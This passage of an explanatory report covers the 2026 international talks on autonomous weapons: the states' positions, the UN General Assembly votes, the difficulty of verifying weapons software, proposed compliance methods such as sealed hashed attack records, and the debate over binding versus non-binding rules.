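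This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of a list of its possible elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The group has 20 days for this task, although its previous, easier one took 30, and any state can still block the report or its recommendation.

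### Where the main states stand

The next table combines what states told a preparatory meeting in September with the proposals and votes that followed.

| State | What it wanted next | View of binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several years of detailed legal and technical work | Prefers a non-binding instrument; sees no proven need for new limits |
| Russia | More discussion within the CCW | Opposed; each state should choose its own form of human control |
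| China | A mandate that every party could accept | Its 2022 paper would prohibit only a very narrow class |
| India | More deliberation, with exchanges of national practice | Non-committal; warns against stigmatising new technology |
| United Kingdom | A mandate with broad support | Did not specify |
| France | Negotiations, but would accept less to keep consensus | Open to them |
| Germany | Further work on a "meaningful instrument" | Did not specify |
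| Japan | Rules that the major powers also accept | In 2024, wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand | Immediate negotiations | In favour of a protocol |
| Singapore | Possibly more detailed expert work | In favour in principle, but not before states with these weapons will join |

The American and Russian positions differ more than their votes suggest. The United States is willing to write down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and what states should do to follow it. Its delegation also proposed voluntary exchanges about national practice as a confidence-building measure. Russia sees no convincing case for any additional restrictions. The United States might therefore accept a detailed non-binding text in 2028, but the text could still fail because Russia objects.

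### Votes in the General Assembly

UN General Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations, and no state can veto them. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Vote in the First Committee | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
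| November 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | Completion of the elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| October 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Russia voted against all four. In October 2026 the United States, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against, while China abstained. Support has stayed almost the same for three years, although the requests have become more demanding. The main change is that the United States has joined the opponents.

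The 2026 resolution asks for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be non-binding, so the 163 votes don't necessarily show support for a treaty. The tally in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* is a better measure, although Jurist describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" a legally binding instrument. The group does not include the United States or Russia.

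The General Assembly has also considered military uses of AI other than weapons. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. This process could eventually cover targeting software such as Maven, which the Geneva talks mostly leave aside because a person formally makes the decision.

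### Why software is hard to verify

Suppose a treaty prohibits drones that select human targets by themselves. A country owns 1,000 physically identical drones, of which 950 wait for an operator to choose the target and 50 run prohibited software. Inspectors who could read the software on 60 randomly chosen drones would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

But if the country gets a day's notice, one technician who needs ten minutes to reload each drone's software can remove the prohibited version from all 50 in a little over eight hours. The inspectors then find nothing, and the technician can reinstall it the next evening. The owner of a nuclear missile cannot make it harmless overnight and restore it the next day.

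Even a country that was keeping its word about the 50 drones might refuse the inspection, because it would help a possible enemy defeat all 1,000. To find out whether a drone can select human targets, inspectors would need to study its software or test it extensively. Either would help them work out which camouflage defeats its sensors and how to jam the drone.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is also hard to apply. A drone with terminal guidance and a drone that looks for its own targets may use almost the same recognition model. Under the treaty, a drone's classification would depend on whether a person had marked the target, which can differ each time a crew uses it. After the reported Kargu-2 attacks in Libya, outsiders could not agree on whether a person had marked the targets.

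### Proposed ways to check

One answer is to place limits on features that others can observe. SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear arms, provides a precedent. It used "functionally related observable differences" to distinguish bombers that could carry out certain missions from similar aircraft that could not. The differences had to affect what the aircraft could do, so a difference in paint would not count.

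A useful observable limit on drones would be one that software cannot overcome, such as battery capacity. A small munition with enough battery for ten minutes cannot search an area for an hour. But the same limit would also ban longer-range drones under full human control, which armed forces want. Limits on where armed drone boats may operate would be easier to accept, and satellites or passing ships could check compliance. These limits would reduce the danger of an incident without revealing how the boats choose targets.

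Another answer is to keep records for use after a disputed attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes that after each attack the force seal its record of the operator's commands and the sensor data. The force would keep the record secret but deposit a cryptographic hash of it with an international body. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If another state later challenged the attack, the force would hand over the record, and inspectors would recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record.

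This would protect secrets better than inspecting every weapon, because the force would disclose only the records in dispute. But a matching hash shows only that a record hasn't changed since the force deposited it. A dishonest force could invent an operator's approval before sealing the record, or not deposit the record at all. A drone destroyed beyond radio range might leave no record. The method is most useful to a force that wants to prove an incident was an accident.

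Inspectors could also watch how a country tests its weapons. They might choose scenarios at random from an agreed list and see only whether the drone attacked, held fire or asked for approval. This would show that the country has a working test programme and at least one version of the software that behaves properly, but not what is installed on drones in the field. A weapon's maker would have much more reason to cheat than Volkswagen, which was exposed in 2015 for selling diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted.

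| Method | What it could establish | How a state could evade it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable limits | Range, numbers, location, behaviour near others | Hide the weapons or break the limit once war starts | Little |
| Sealed records | That the record of an attack has not changed since deposit | Record false data or omit attacks | Selected attacks |
| Observed tests | How one version behaves in agreed scenarios | Install different software in the field | Some strengths and weaknesses |
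| Software inspection | What a particular weapon runs that day | Change the software before or afterwards | Possibly how to defeat the weapon |

Combining these methods would make cheating harder. If a force claimed to use only human-selected targets, its records, its observed tests and any wreckage the enemy recovered would have to be consistent with that claim. A captured drone with no radio receiver, for instance, could not have received an operator's approval in flight. But this evidence accumulates over many attacks, so it is more useful for exposing a pattern of violations than for reassuring anyone before a war.

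Some agreements work without verification. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, but states adopted it before anyone used the weapons in war, and 111 states had joined by May 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also lacks a verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. The potential gain from cheating seems to matter as much as the chance of being caught.

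The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and autonomous weapons that target people. A state gains little by cheating on the first prohibition, because its own commanders would not want an unpredictable weapon. An army would give up much more by obeying the second, particularly if jamming had cut off its piloted drones. The second prohibition would therefore need stronger verification, but it is also harder to verify.

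### The dispute over binding rules

Supporters of a treaty think the present law leaves too much to each government. Austria told the September meeting that without legal clarity, a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. New Zealand argued that a treaty would set common obligations and provide a durable framework. On this view, states need not agree on every detail before negotiations begin, because they settle details by negotiating. Austria added that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

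A treaty on autonomous weapons could also be useful without Russia or the United States. Neither country joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, nor did China, but the ban led most other countries to give up the mines and made their use harder to defend. However, between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the ban because they feared a Russian invasion. States might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason if an enemy had not joined it.

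In its paper of 4 November, the United States argued for non-binding rules because governments could apply them at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise them more easily as technology and military practice changed. The United States also argues that well-used autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians, so a premature prohibition might lead to more deaths. Singapore considers a binding instrument the "gold standard", but argues that one without the states that have these weapons would hardly be effective.

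This is persuasive on speed, since the Political Declaration went from launch to 58 endorsers in less than two years. But the same record shows how easily a government can lose interest in a promise it has not made to any particular state. The United States sponsored that declaration in 2023, endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 and declined the one from A Coruña in 2026. If it wants other states to prefer non-binding rules to a treaty, it would help its case by reporting publicly on how it carries out its own declaration.

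Russia argues for relying on existing law. Every state in Geneva accepts that humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and this law prohibits indiscriminate attacks whether or not they use AI. Rules written for a particular technology can become outdated, while the principles of distinction and proportionality have outlasted many generations of weapons. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can make attacks more discriminating, and that each state should decide how to keep these weapons under human control.

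This argument is strongest on the draft prohibitions, several of which only repeat existing law. Its weakness is that existing law does not settle the questions on which states disagree, such as how long a weapon may search without supervision or when a software update requires a new review. If each government answers these questions for itself, its neighbours have no common rule by which to judge its conduct. Jurist reports that most governments at the conference thought the laws of war had not been designed for automated targeting decisions.

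The majority could still negotiate elsewhere. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to leave the CCW, as supporters of the bans on mines and cluster munitions did. The General Assembly could vote to start treaty talks. Russia, India and South Korea warn that rival forums would produce divided rules, as does South Africa, which supports negotiations. A breakaway treaty could clearly ban weapons that target people, which the consensus rule makes very unlikely in Geneva, but it would probably begin without the states whose autonomous weapons its members fear most.
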